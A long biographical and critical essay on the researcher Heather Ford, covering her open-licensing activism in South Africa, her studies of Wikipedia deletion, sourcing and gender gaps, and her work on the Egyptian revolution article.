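# Heather Ford: from open-content activism to digital media scholarship

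## Creative Commons South Africa and iCommons, 2000 to 2008

Heather Ford is a South African researcher who studies how people produce and check knowledge online. She is a professor in the School of Communications at the University of Technology Sydney, where she holds an Australian Research Council Future Fellowship. Before becoming an academic, she spent most of a decade working for non-profit organisations, much of it campaigning for copyright licences that let people share and adapt each other's work.

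### Open content, the commons and Wikipedia

Copyright attaches to a text, photograph or recording as soon as someone makes it. Until the copyright expires, anyone else who wants to copy, translate or adapt the work needs permission, apart from some narrow exceptions for purposes such as private study. Open content is material whose owner has given broad permission in advance. Creative Commons, an American non-profit that the law professor Lawrence Lessig and others set up in 2001, writes standard licences that owners can use to give this permission.

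An author who uses a Creative Commons licence keeps the copyright and chooses the conditions of use. Users must always credit the author ("attribution"). The author can also forbid commercial use, forbid adaptations ("no derivatives"), or require adaptations to be released on the same terms ("share-alike"). Share-alike applies only to adaptations, so it cannot be combined with no derivatives, which leaves six possible licences. *The African Digital Commons* (Armstrong and Ford, 2005) describes three layers in each licence: a plain-language summary, the full legal text, and a machine-readable version that lets search engines find works by their terms of use. It also briefly notes that some of these licences forbid adaptation, which does not fit easily with its own account of open content as material people may use and even adapt.

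The word "commons" comes from pasture that a village shared, where each household had a right to graze cattle and a duty not to misuse the land. Armstrong and Ford apply the idea to information. They say a commons should be open to people who are not rich, and the community should build and maintain it for everyone's benefit. It should have enough depth and variety to be worth having, and people must know where to find it and be free to reuse and adapt its contents. Unlike grass, information does not run out, since a person who shares knowledge still has it.

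Wikipedia was perhaps the best-known open content project of the time. Volunteers write it, and almost anyone can change almost any article. The software keeps every earlier version, so other volunteers can compare versions and undo bad edits. Wikipedia relies on a rule called verifiability, which requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source such as a book, journal or newspaper. Editors add footnotes for this purpose and may delete claims that lack them. They cannot rely on their own knowledge, however sound, or on something a whole district knows but nobody has published.

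### From journalism to Creative Commons

Ford took a journalism degree at Rhodes University in Grahamstown between 1996 and 1999. She then managed digital information for the Electoral Institute of Southern Africa until 2002. In 2002 and 2003 she worked in Johannesburg and London, running the ICT Policy Monitor project of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of non-profit groups that promote affordable internet access. The project tracked the technology and intellectual property laws that African governments were making.

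Two meetings in 2003 drew Ford to licensing. Wakabi (2005), in *Launch party inspires*, traces Creative Commons South Africa to a chance meeting between Ford and Lessig at Oxford, after which she told everyone she knew about the licences and found them polite but completely sceptical. Later that year she held a Reuters digital fellowship at Stanford, where Lessig taught. Andrew Rens, a South African lawyer, was there for a conference on internet law. According to Rens, in *New leadership at Creative Commons South Africa*, Lessig asked him over lunch to head the legal side of a South African project and suggested that he meet Ford. Rens and Ford had coffee in the law school canteen.

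### Creative Commons South Africa

They based the project at the LINK Centre, a research and training body for communications policy at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Ford ran the public side and Rens handled the legal side.

Their first task was "porting", Creative Commons' term for having local lawyers rewrite the generic licences in terms that courts and practising attorneys in their country would recognise. Rens produced a first South African draft in July 2004. Creative Commons (2004) announced the drafts that October, when nine countries had finished licences and twelve others were still drafting theirs. In March 2005 lawyers, academics and members of civil society groups went through the details at workshops in Johannesburg and Cape Town. Ford later recalled that the recording industry's association had also sent people to the drafting workshops.

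The launch took place on 25 May 2005 at the Rosebank Hotel in Johannesburg, where Wakabi saw the organisers bring in extra chairs for an audience perhaps twice as large as they had expected. South Africa became the first African jurisdiction with its own licences and, by Creative Commons' (2005) count, the eighteenth overall. Rens later drafted a second version of the licences and helped organise translations of the plain-language summary into Afrikaans, Sesotho and isiZulu.

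The evening also opened a conference, "Commons-sense: Towards an African Digital Information Commons", which drew 120 people from around Africa and beyond, according to Creative Commons (2005). The conference was part of the Commons-sense Project, which Ford managed at the LINK Centre with funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The project team promoted the licences in southern Africa, wrote training materials, studied open publishing across the continent and worked with Brazilian activists on strategies for developing countries. It compiled *The African Digital Commons*, a directory of people and projects, on a wiki that anyone could edit, and invited the people running the projects to correct their entries. In November 2005 Ford's team released a multimedia course on copyright and its alternatives. Ito (2005) praised the course as a good use of the licences in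 *Learning Commons launches 'Copyright, copyleft and everything in between'*.

The *African Digital Commons* guide is the clearest example of what a licence permitted, because it spells out its own terms. It was released under the South African version of the attribution and share-alike licence. A teacher could put the whole guide on a school website or print it for a class without asking. A publisher could translate it and sell the translation without paying the LINK Centre, and anyone could cut it up to make a poem. Each new version had to credit the original and carry the same licence, so a publisher who sold a translation could not stop a rival from copying it and selling it for less.

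The Mail and Guardian Online, a Johannesburg news site, chose looser terms for Blogmark, its free blogging service. It used the attribution licence, which requires only credit. Armstrong and Ford reported that Blogmark had about 800 South African bloggers and over 1,500 visitors a day within a few months. They thought the home page had helped because it listed the newest posts rather than the most popular, so beginners could count on being seen. The Highway Africa News Agency, the Shuttleworth Foundation and Thutong, the national education portal, also adopted Creative Commons licences. At the conference, the publisher of the Human Sciences Research Council reported that its print revenue had risen by 270 per cent after it began to offer its research free online. This was a single publisher with a parliamentary grant, and the figure alone cannot show how much of the rise came from the free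 copies.

Later accounts differ on Ford's title. Documents from 2004 and 2005 also use different titles, but they are fairly consistent about her role. Creative Commons wrote in October 2004 that she "directs the overall South African effort", and its launch announcement called her director and, with Rens, a project lead. The guide she wrote with Armstrong uses "Public Lead". The conference programme, LINK Centre's *Commons-sense* (2005), lists her as manager of the Commons-sense Project, which was a separate job. "Founder" came into use later. Creative Commons' *South Africa* (2008) names Ford and Rens as the chapter's founders, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Heather Ford* uses "co-founder". Documents from the time therefore support both "director" and "public lead", and "first public lead" is also accurate because Dave Duarte took over that role only later. "Co-founder" is a fair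 description in hindsight. Calling her "founder" without mentioning Rens gives her too much credit, though Rens himself attributed the movement's growth largely to her vision and energy.

### The case for flexible copyright in Africa

In the October 2004 announcement, Ford started her argument from medicine. She pointed to the Treatment Action Campaign, which had won cheaper HIV drugs, and to South Africa's part in pressing for a "development agenda" at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for copyright and patents. Three years earlier, 39 drug companies had taken the South African government to court over a law that made generic medicines easier to produce and import, and had withdrawn after an international outcry. In *Africa and the Digital Information Commons*, Armstrong and Ford (2006) described an emerging view that governments could treat learning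 materials in a similar way, by using exceptions already in world trade rules.

They also made an economic argument that companies in rich countries owned much of the world's copyrighted material, so Africans mostly paid for it and seldom earned from it. Digital publishing could make matters worse, because a library that stopped paying for a database lost access to all of it, while one that cancelled a printed journal kept the old issues. Technical locks on files blocked copying even by students and blind readers whom the law permitted to copy. Since 2002, 30 South African libraries and research institutes, bargaining as a group, had spent about 100 million rand on 53 databases, and would have spent about 280 million on separate deals.

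Meanwhile, in trade talks, the United States was asking southern African governments for longer copyright terms and limits on "parallel importing", which means importing genuine products from countries where they are cheaper. Achal Prabhala, who ran a regional project on access to learning materials, told the conference that under such a deal South Africa could not, for example, import a book from India for one dollar that cost 300 dollars in Britain.

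Creative Commons addressed these complaints less directly than it might seem, because a voluntary licence works only where the owner wants to share. It cannot lower the price of that British book or restore access to a lapsed database. Armstrong and Ford in effect pursued both wider legal exceptions for existing works and open licences for new ones. The case for open licences was strongest for work that the public had already paid for. In December 2006 Ford told Jacobson, in *Interview with Heather Ford of iCommons*, that governments needed no new statute for the licences but should use them to make publicly funded information accessible.

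She was more careful about artists. In an interview with Subramoney (2005), in *Creative Commons*, she said that academics had an ethical duty to release their work, while musicians stood to gain free exposure and sometimes a better share of sales. She mentioned Magnatune, a website that paid artists half the profits on their CDs, but described the commercial side as purely "experimental". In a quotation from the same week, in *Science, Creative Commons and Britney Spears* (Kezio-Musoke, 2005), she tells a workshop that people who use the licences will never make money from their work and will invite plagiarism. Given the interview, this is hard to credit as her own view. She was speaking about the difficulty of promoting the licences and was probably reporting what sceptics told her.

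Armstrong and Ford also argued that Africa was culturally well suited to shared creation, citing *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that a person is a person through other people. But they also listed obstacles that weaken this argument. Only 1.7 per cent of Africans were online, more than half of them in South Africa and Egypt. A community that creates things together may still not want to give them to strangers, and many people distrusted open sharing because they had so often heard of outsiders taking local knowledge.

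People at the launch and the conference also raised objections. At the launch, Bob Jolliffe argued with Rens that the supposedly universal Creative Commons licences were not legitimate because they rested on American law. Rens replied years later that the South African drafters had tried not to rely on it unduly. He added that the movement had since rebuilt its general licences on international treaties, which largely concedes Jolliffe's point. A conference report published alongside Assefa (2005), *An African guide to Creative Commons*, records that Bhavini Kalan of the National Advisory Council on Innovation defended patents as a support for small businesses and a bargaining chip for developing countries. Lessig answered that the government was following the American line. Kalan's argument concerned inventions, which Creative Commons licences do not cover.

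Mogege Mosimege of the Department of Science and Technology raised the deepest objection, warning against trampling on the holders of indigenous knowledge, most of them in poor communities. Copyright suits such knowledge badly because it protects works fixed in writing or on a recording, lasts for a limited term, and usually treats works as private property. Open licences have the same problem, since only a copyright owner can grant one, and a healing practice that generations have shared may have no such owner. Armstrong and Ford accepted much of this. They thought communities might have good reason to keep some knowledge, such as sacred rituals, off the internet, and might in other cases use a public record to prove that the knowledge was theirs. Ford later told Cabrera-Balleza that communal knowledge is prey to whoever first decides to write it down. By 2010 she was saying that neither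 Creative Commons nor Wikipedia included the developing world well enough.

### iCommons

iCommons began as the Creative Commons project, run from Berlin, that recruited volunteers to port the licences. In June 2005 about a hundred of them, from more than 40 jurisdictions, met in Boston, and many wanted to do more than adapt legal texts. That November, Lessig (2005) announced in *CC in Review* that porting would stay with Creative Commons, while iCommons would become a separate British non-profit at the centre of a federation of movements for free culture and knowledge, with activists from around the world on its board. Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, was on the board.

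iCommons gained a board and a broader purpose in 2005, but Creative Commons still funded it and kept final authority over it. *Company Overview for ICOMMONS LTD. (05398065)*, from the British register at Companies House, shows that the company was incorporated in March 2005 as Creative Commons International Limited and renamed eight months later. It was a company limited by guarantee, a form that has no shareholders and is ultimately controlled by its members. Its only member was Creative Commons, which was also its guarantor and sponsor, as Ford wrote in a message that appears in openDemocracy's *What should iCommons be doing*. In December 2006 she still described iCommons to Jacobson as a subsidiary that used its parent's infrastructure and support.

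Ford was executive director of iCommons from 2006 to 2008. Although the company was British, she insisted on putting its headquarters in the global South and ran it from Johannesburg. She told Jacobson that Creative Commons had solved one problem by giving creators a way to mark the terms on which they shared their work. She wanted iCommons to work on the others, including internet access and how large groups could produce films, music or textbooks together, as programmers did with free software. In 2006, her team worked with radio stations and sound archives to run a contest in which young South African musicians remixed the sounds of traditional instruments such as the mbira and the mouth bow.

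The organisation worked mostly on an annual summit, which Creative Commons' *iCommons.org* (2006) presented as the main driver of its plans. After the 2007 summit in Dubrovnik, Ford wrote in iCommons' *Lab Report July August* that her office was preparing the next one, finishing a new website and starting a leadership development project. From 2007 to 2009 she sat on the advisory board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and raises money for it.

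Ford's message in openDemocracy was part of a "revisioning" of iCommons. She wrote that iCommons now had a small core team with its own policies and culture. The accompanying article proposed that member projects register with iCommons and that the staff poll them regularly to decide what to work on, so its basic purpose was evidently still open to debate. Ford left in 2008. The company appointed a new director as late as 2011, according to Companies House, and was dissolved in November 2016.

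Creative Commons South Africa moved to the University of Cape Town, where the legal scholar Tobias Schonwetter succeeded Rens. Ford, Rens and their colleague Kerryn McKay had meanwhile set up a second body, The African Commons Project, to work on issues that licences could not settle, including broadband policy, the digitisation of heritage and public access to state-funded research. Its more modest work included blogging classes at a society for the aged in Durban. Ford helped to teach them, according to Rising Voices' *Latest posts by Heather Ford*, and afterwards wrote up what had gone wrong and what had gone right.

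## Berkeley and Ushahidi: how volunteers check sources, 2009 to 2012

### From campaigner to researcher

In 2009 Ford moved to the United States for a master's degree at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. In her blog post *A new chapter*, Ford (2011) attributed the move to hard questions she had begun to ask about iCommons. She explained it more fully in a 2021 episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, *Wikipedia, The Last Bastion of Truth Online with Heather Ford*. She said she had been "kind of an activist for Wikipedia" but had become upset by the free software movement's focus on the United States and on particular ways of thinking.

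In 2010, Ford complained about the developing world's place in Creative Commons and Wikipedia. She later wrote on her Wikipedia user page that she had grown more sceptical of the movement's claims, but she kept using its licences. Her first conference paper on Wikipedia and her report for Ushahidi, a Kenyan software non-profit, both came out under the attribution and share-alike licence, as *The African Digital Commons* had.

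Ford took a class at Berkeley with Jenna Burrell in ethnography, the close study of a group through observation, interviews and the records it leaves. She thought ethnography would let her combine journalism with systematic research. For her master's project, she interviewed students and staff at the School of Information about how information moved around the school and how the architecture affected the way they dealt with each other. In 2010 she worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group in San Francisco, on a Google Policy Fellowship, which paid students to work at organisations concerned with internet policy.

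### Why Wikipedia deletes articles

English Wikipedia had about 1,750 administrators, experienced volunteers with the power to delete articles. An administrator could delete an article without discussion if it met one of 24 criteria for "speedy deletion", such as meaningless text or duplication of an existing article. In other cases, an editor had to nominate the article for deletion and open a debate. After about seven days, an administrator, usually one who had not taken part, closed the debate and announced the result.

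Ford studied both procedures with R. Stuart Geiger, who was also at the School of Information. Geiger and Ford (2011), in *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes*, collected the public record of every deletion debate and every deleted article from June 2007 to July 2011. Long fieldwork among editors had shown that administrators routinely log a short code when they delete something. "G1", for instance, means patent nonsense, and "A7" means the article does not indicate why its subject is important. A program could therefore count the reasons for more than a million deletions. It could also check whether each person in a debate had joined one before.

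Administrators deleted 2,244,952 articles in those four years, nearly 60 per cent of them by the speedy procedure. The most common reason was A7, with 497,397 articles, or 37 per cent of speedy deletions. Advertising accounted for 7.6 per cent, patent nonsense for 6.6 per cent and pure vandalism for 5.1 per cent. Most debates had between four and twelve participants, and in 74 per cent of debates, everyone had taken part in one before. Only 17.6 per cent of the people whose articles came up for debate joined in.

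Geiger and Ford concluded that the vast majority of speedily deleted articles could count as encyclopedic but did not fit Wikipedia's standards. Their figures do not support this. The categories they left out of the comparison include attack pages, copyright infringements, empty pages, broken redirects and pages their authors wanted deleted, which make up more than a fifth of speedy deletions. That leaves A7 as the main evidence, and counting codes does not distinguish a good short article about a Kenyan company from a teenager's page about himself. A reader of Ford's *Why Wikipedia articles are deleted* (2011) asked whether A7 might just be the default menu choice. Ford guessed that it was not and promised to check.

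Ford later overstated the result in *The search for Wikipedia's edges* (2016), writing that a majority of deleted articles fell under "no indication of importance", when the share was 22 per cent of all deletions. The evidence on participation is stronger. Regulars dominated the debates, and most authors did not defend their work, though the logs cannot show whether they were unaware of the debate, did not care or had already left. Geiger and Ford suspected that many newcomers did not know they had to state why a subject mattered, or how to add citations to prove it.

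### "The Missing Wikipedians"

Ford's chapter "The Missing Wikipedians" appeared in *Critical Point of View*, a collection edited by Lovink and Tkacz (2011). Ford doubted the common expectation that Africans would start writing Wikipedia in their own languages as internet access spread. Using a Kenyan joke as her main example, she questioned whether they would join in large numbers and whether they would choose the smaller Wikipedias.

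In the 1990s "Makmende" was Kenyan street slang for a hero, a mangling of Clint Eastwood's line "Go ahead, make my day". Early in 2010 the group Just a Band revived Makmende in a music video, Kenyans traded jokes about him online, and fans wrote an English Wikipedia article about him. Administrators deleted it repeatedly, first as patent nonsense, then as copyright infringement and then as vandalism. Editors also said it lacked reliable sources and any claim to notability, Wikipedia's requirement that independent published sources have covered a subject enough to justify an article. One defender answered that there was hardly anything online about African influences in the 1980s and 1990s.

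On 24 March the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its website that Makmende had drawn more than 24,300 hits in a week and 19,200 fans on Facebook. A Wikipedia administrator deleted the Makmende article again. Ethan Zuckerman, an American internet researcher, protested on his blog that the newest version was well sourced and that Wikipedia could hardly recruit editors from the developing world by deleting articles on what mattered to them. CNN and the American magazine *Fast Company* then covered the story, as did many Kenyan publications, most of which were not online. Editors voted to keep the article, citing the *Wall Street Journal* as proof of notability.

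Why did the fans not write in Swahili, where nobody was likely to stop them? Google had been offering Kenyans incentives to write for Swahili Wikipedia only two months earlier, yet it had no article on Makmende. Ford used the sociologist Peter Kollock's four reasons why people contribute to something that everyone can use for free:

- People contribute when they expect others to help in return. English Wikipedia had about 40,000 active editors and the Swahili version about 20. Phares Kariuki, who started the Makmende page, told Ford that an article on his high school would take six years to build up.
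- They want a reputation. English Wikipedia received nine million views an hour, against 1,700 for the Swahili version.
- They want to have an effect. Here the Swahili version had an advantage, because its few editors were more likely to accept a change, but Ford thought an article on Kenya's first internet craze would do more to widen the English one.
- They see a need. Many Kenyans used English for business and regarded Swahili as mainly a spoken language, so they may have felt less need for a Swahili encyclopedia than outsiders supposed.

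Ford therefore thought the people left out had the most reason to write for English Wikipedia and the least chance of getting past its editors. Faster connections would not be enough to bring them in. She cited Morten Rask's comparison of 12 language versions, which linked participation more closely to human development, including education and living standards, than to broadband. She also cited a Palo Alto Research Center study that found other editors were undoing the work of occasional contributors at a growing rate. Its researchers had suggested that Wikipedia was running out of easy subjects. Ford replied that Wikipedia had plenty of gaps but needed a way to judge whether a subject was notable locally.

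Makmende is a single case, and Ford herself said on the podcast that the story had many complicating factors. Nonsense, copyright and vandalism are different complaints from a lack of notability, and some of the early versions may have deserved deletion. Ford's analysis of motives also relies heavily on Kariuki. But the outcome of the dispute does support her, because coverage in an American newspaper settled whether a joke was important in Kenya.

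She found a similar case when she interviewed Wikipedia editors in Nairobi in 2011, after joining Ushahidi. In *Writing up rather than writing down* (2012), Ford and Geiger describe a new editor who began an article on Nairobi Java House, a chain he called Kenya's equivalent of Starbucks. He listed its branches and cited its website and a Kenyan newspaper. Within half an hour, other editors had twice tagged the page for speedy deletion under A7. An administrator later rewrote it and cited the British *Guardian*, which had described the café as the only place in Nairobi to find export-grade Kenyan coffee.

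Another editor, Kipsizoo, had organised volunteers to photograph public buildings and write short articles to accompany the pictures. The articles came up for deletion almost at once, and he could not tell whether a person or a program was responsible. His group turned to Swahili Wikipedia instead. Ford and Geiger called the missing skill a kind of literacy. An effective editor had to know what each code meant, where to post a protest and who would read it, and nobody could learn this just by reading the article more closely. They sensibly avoided judging whether the deletions were right, since some of the articles contained very little.

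Ford was in Nairobi when the Kenyan army entered Somalia in October 2011, and saw editors nominate the Wikipedia article about the operation for deletion on grounds of notability. In *Isolated vs overlapping narratives* (2013) she argued that what local people were saying could be valuable, even though Wikipedia discourages social media as a source. This is harder to argue than the case for Kenyan newspapers, because a reader in another country can, with effort, obtain a newspaper but has no way to check what people were saying in Nairobi.

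### Ushahidi and SwiftRiver

Ushahidi, whose name means "testimony" in Swahili, began during the violence that followed Kenya's December 2007 election. On 3 January 2008 the lawyer and blogger Ory Okolloh proposed a website where people could report incidents online or by mobile phone and see them on a map. She also wanted it to serve as a memorial. She told the Nieman Foundation that volunteers had it running within three days. Ushahidi then developed the software as a free tool, and groups in other countries used it to map disasters and monitor elections.

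Anyone could send a report, so the people running a map had to decide which reports to believe. Ford gave an example from the 2010 Chilean earthquake, when the local team received two messages, one through the platform and one through Twitter, about an English speaker trapped under a building in Santiago. Two messages that agree may still come from the same person, and a rescue team sent to the wrong building cannot help people elsewhere. Ushahidi was developing SwiftRiver to help with this problem. The software would gather posts and reports about an event as they appeared and let a group sort them together and filter out irrelevant or false ones.

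In March 2011, Jon Gosier of Ushahidi interviewed Ford for a job as an ethnographer. He told her that an essay from her Wikipedia research was one of the reasons he had thought of creating the job. Most such jobs required a doctorate. Ford (2013) writes in *Being a student ethnographer* that Ushahidi had never hired an ethnographer and that its funder had never paid for ethnographic research. In October 2011 she introduced Ethnography Matters, a group blog where she and other researchers discussed their methods.

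The best-supported dates for the job are June 2011 to about July 2012. Her university profile lists a September 2011 start, but her blog gives 1 June in posts written before and after that date. September may be when the Wikipedia project began. Some biographies list the job as lasting until October 2012, when she started her doctorate at Oxford.

Ford's first advice to Ushahidi, in a memo to the team, was to find out how people already verified reports and improve on that, instead of starting with complex algorithms (Ford, 2011, *What's an ethnographer doing working for a software company anyway?*). Wikipedia was a good place to look, because its editors had years of practice at sorting conflicting news in public.

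### How editors handled breaking news

Ushahidi's original idea was an algorithm that would score each source for reliability, partly by how often users had chosen it or voted for it, and suggest the best sources for a subject. Ford explained in MediaShift (2012) that her task was to find out what editors looked at so that the algorithm could use it. She wanted to know how people far from an event pieced together what was happening, and how software might help them.

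She planned 10 to 20 interviews, but the first editors she met worked on such different subjects that she decided to concentrate on one article. She chose the English article on the 2011 Egyptian revolution, which later became the subject of her book. She examined its edits, statistics and hundreds of discussion pages from 25 January, when the protests began, to 12 February, just after President Mubarak resigned. She also interviewed some of the editors. She used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. She labelled what people were doing in each exchange, compared exchanges with the same label and looked for unstated assumptions.

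Editors alerted each other to new reports on the discussion page and looked for at least two independent sources for a claim. If they could not find a second, they sometimes waited for one. They took still images from videos and added captions. They relied on eyewitness material at first and replaced it over time with secondary sources such as news reports. They also removed some citations because a page with too many took too long to load, so the finished article showed only part of the checking they had done.

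Ford also found that the source in the footnote was often not where the editor had learned the fact. An editor might read something in one source and cite another, because other editors were likely to object to sources from outside the established Western media. She learned this only because an early interviewee urged her to ask about sources that editors had not cited. The finding suggests a weakness in verifiability, since a footnote can support a statement and still misrepresent where the information came from.

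These findings turned her against the ranking. An editor could not decide whether to use a source in a particular article from a score for past accuracy alone. The decision also depended on whether the news was still breaking, how many secondary sources the article already had and what part the source had played in events. Judith Miller's reports in the *New York Times* before the Iraq War were misinformation, but an article on the war might need to cite them. Ford also objected that Ushahidi would have to keep the formula secret to stop people from gaming it, while Wikipedia's authority depended on readers being able to check its sources. This objection is weaker than the first, because a secret score might still help an editor find sources, as long as the article cited them openly.

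Ushahidi could borrow the editors' way of working. Ford recommended giving each source its own space, where a group could record what the source said, whether anyone had confirmed it and why the group had used it. Software could also display the signs of reliability separately instead of combining them into one number. She thought a descriptive guide to each country's main media would be more useful than a list of the most cited outlets, which would put the BBC at the top and be little help with a breaking story elsewhere.

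She presented the work at Wikimania, the annual Wikipedia conference, in July 2012 and uploaded the 57-page working paper, *Managing sources in rapidly evolving global news articles on the English Wikipedia*, at the end of August. Its main case, the Egyptian article, was unusual because it had many editors and the world's press was on the scene. A crisis map of a small town might have neither, so waiting for a second independent source could mean waiting too long. Her recommendations never got a lasting trial in SwiftRiver, because Ushahidi later stopped developing it and kept to its mapping software.

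## Oxford, Leeds and UNSW: the research behind Writing the Revolution, 2012 to 2022

### From Oxford to Sydney

Ford took her doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, with a grant from the university's Clarendon Fund. Her supervisors were Eric Meyer and Mark Graham, a geographer whose maps had shown how much more coverage Wikipedia had of places in rich countries than in poor ones. The institute dates her studies from October 2012 to October 2015, while her University of Technology Sydney profile gives August 2012 to September 2015.

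In September 2015 Ford became University Academic Fellow in Digital Methods at the University of Leeds. The Software Sustainability Institute also made her a fellow. In a profile for the institute, she said the Leeds job had let her plan research on the design of websites written by their users, especially as automated systems began to draw on them.

Ford's post at Leeds ended in December 2017, and on 1 February 2018 she started as a senior lecturer at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. It is unclear when she left. Her profile lists 30 September 2018 as the end of the UNSW post, but the first role it lists at the University of Technology Sydney, coordinator of the honours programme, begins on 15 July 2020. The 2018 end date may be a mistake, because Ford announced on her blog that she would co-supervise up to four doctoral students at UNSW, which would be an odd commitment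 in an eight-month job. However, that plan does not show how long she stayed.

### "Fact Factories"

Ford's thesis, *Fact Factories* (2015), begins with the deleted Makmende article and withdraws part of her earlier explanation. She had first blamed Wikipedia's mostly white, Western and male editors for refusing to see that something far away mattered. She had come to think that a few scattered editors had each read the policy in their own way, using software that split an article into pieces for them to check. They could check a piece for vandalism or copied text without having to ask what Makmende meant to Kenyans.

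Ford asked how Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, had changed who counts as an expert and who has the power to represent the world. She studied two of its articles through their edit records, the discussions around them and interviews with editors. She used "trace interviewing", asking people to explain the digital record of what they did. She also borrowed the historian Mary Morgan's idea that some facts "travel" better than others, and followed each article's facts to see how far they travelled and what helped them.

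One article was about surr, a traditional Indian game. The article came out of the Oral Citations Project, whose volunteers recorded interviews with local experts on subjects that had few published sources. Most of the English Wikipedia editors who responded opposed the project, because nobody could check the interviews independently. The other article, on the 2011 Egyptian revolution, had a huge readership within days. The two subjects differed in almost every way, including how many journalists had written about them, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

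Ford concluded that power on Wikipedia was unequal but not hierarchical, and that people who understood its software, symbols and policies tended to prevail over people who knew the subject. She gave the example of Timothy Messer-Kruse, a history professor who had studied Chicago's Haymarket riot for ten years. When he corrected the Wikipedia article, other editors undid his changes as original research. He later published a book on the riot and cited it, and they undid his changes again because he had a conflict of interest.

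Ford also argued that Wikipedia editors help to create facts rather than merely collect them, because they choose which sources to trust and how to state each fact. They usually favour established authorities and leave out knowledge that nobody has written down. Other websites copy Wikipedia, so these choices affect the people and places concerned there too. Two articles and a few well-known disputes can show how this happens, but not how often it does.

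### Where Wikipedia's citations come from

During her doctorate, Ford also worked with computer scientists on a much larger body of evidence. *Getting to the Source* (Ford, Musicant and colleagues, 2013) compared Wikipedia's policy on sources with what editors cited. The policy prefers secondary sources, such as a history book or a news analysis, to primary ones, such as a census table or a company's own website. Tertiary sources, such as other encyclopedias, summarise secondary ones.

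The team examined 30 random articles to learn how editors marked their references, and then searched every article on English Wikipedia as of May 2012. They found about 67 million citations in 3.5 million articles, according to the *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. Two people classified a random sample of 500 citations. About 53 per cent were to secondary sources, more than 30 per cent to primary sources and about 13 per cent to tertiary sources. Editors cited associations such as non-profits almost as often as scholarly publishers, and much of the cited material came from governments.

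The team located publishers by the country code in their web addresses, such as ".za" for South Africa. If an address had none, they looked up the country of the site's administrator. Ford and Musicant reported in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Full disclosure* (2014) that 56 per cent of the publishers were in the United States and 13 per cent in Britain. Australia, Germany, India and a few other countries had 2 or 3 per cent each.

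With 500 citations the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the American majority is fairly secure. It is harder to interpret, because an administrator's address may not be where the information came from, and an article about Ohio will naturally cite American publishers. Ford and Musicant realized they needed to look at particular kinds of article, and planned a larger study of articles about places to measure how much of the information came from the place itself. Musicant soon found that registries limited the number of lookups and that several, including those for Russian and Malaysian sites, returned no country.

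Later studies agree that editors rely heavily on the press. *Finding News Citations for Wikipedia* (2017) reports that Ford and her colleagues found news to be among the most cited kinds of secondary source. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Wikipedia with Elon Musk's AI-written Grokipedia, counted 40 mainstream media outlets and only two academic sites among the 100 domains that Wikipedia cites most. Those domains account for only about 30 per cent of Wikipedia's sources.

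### The gender gap

At Leeds, Ford wrote with Judy Wajcman, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, about why so few women edit Wikipedia. They put women's share of editors at less than ten per cent. In 2014 Jimmy Wales admitted that Wikipedia had "completely failed" to meet its goal of 25 per cent by 2015. Many researchers had tried to explain the gap by women's confidence, technical skills or dislike of conflict. In *'Anyone can edit', not everyone does* (2017), Ford and Wajcman objected that this made women the problem. They instead examined Wikipedia's infrastructure, in which they included its ideas about knowledge, its software and its policies. The paper is a conceptual argument that draws on Ford's fieldwork and other people's studies.

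They traced verifiability to two older traditions, the citation of authorities in science and the open source code of free software. Scholars and journalists have written less about women than about men, so an editor who writes about a woman has fewer sources to cite, and other editors have a reason to reject the article. Zara Rahman, for instance, tried to give more weight to the early wireless technology that the 1940s film star Hedy Lamarr had invented. Other editors undid her changes, arguing that historical sources gave more weight to Lamarr's acting.

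Ford and Wajcman made a similar argument about software. Editors with automated tools are more effective than those who use only the standard editing page, and the people who write the tools are even more likely than other editors to be men. Women made up about a quarter of the Wikimedia Foundation's product and engineering staff. Policies could also shut people out, because editors who knew the rules could use them to win arguments. Between mid-2003 and late 2005, administrative pages multiplied nearly eight times as fast as articles. In another study, women editors had said they stayed away from certain kinds of work to avoid harassment.

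The argument about sources is the most convincing, because a rule that depends on published work will repeat the omissions in that work whoever does the editing. The arguments about software and policy are weaker. Complicated code and rules put off new male editors too, and the paper does not measure how much more they put off women. Ford and Wajcman also cite a study that found a gender gap in editing only among people with strong internet skills, which suggests that technical difficulty is not the whole explanation. They repeat Ford's mistaken claim that most deleted articles were removed for "no indication of importance". They proposed having a wider range of people shape the software and rules, as well as having more women edit.

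### How editors wrote the Egyptian revolution

MIT Press published *Writing the Revolution* on 15 November 2022, more than a decade after Ford began studying the Egyptian article. She had examined the article's first weeks for Ushahidi, mainly to see how editors checked their sources. In the book she asked how they had decided what kind of event the article described, and what happened to that decision afterwards.

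An editor who called himself The Egyptian Liberal, a democracy activist in his twenties, wrote the first version of the article on 24 January 2011, the day before the planned protests. Nobody knew whether people would turn up. His only citation was to a report by the news agency AFP about what was due to happen. He published the article at 3.26 the next afternoon, a few hours after the protests began, according to *Shaping history*, Ford's essay in The Conversation about her research. Software immediately put three warning tags at the top.

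Wikipedia has a rule that it is "not a crystal ball", so editors are supposed to wait until an event's importance is clear. The Israeli editor Dror Kamir wrote to a mailing list that the article almost seemed to have come before the events. A draft had in fact been written in advance, but Kamir could not have known this, since Ford learned about it only when she interviewed The Egyptian Liberal.

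The Egyptian Liberal also told influential editors that the article was online and needed their support. Ford told Reimagining the Internet that this kind of lobbying was against the rules but that everyone did it. In the first 24 hours, 42 other editors joined him and the article went through 130 edits. They added citations quickly to make it harder for sceptics to argue that it was too early for an article. When American editors went to bed, people in Egypt and elsewhere took over. The editors Ford had met in Nairobi rarely had this kind of help.

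Editors argued about the title for most of the protests. Some wanted to change "2011 Egyptian protests" to "2011 Egyptian revolution" and pointed to news organisations that used the word "revolution". Others replied that the *New York Times* did not, and cited figures from Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. Experienced editors kept changing the title back.

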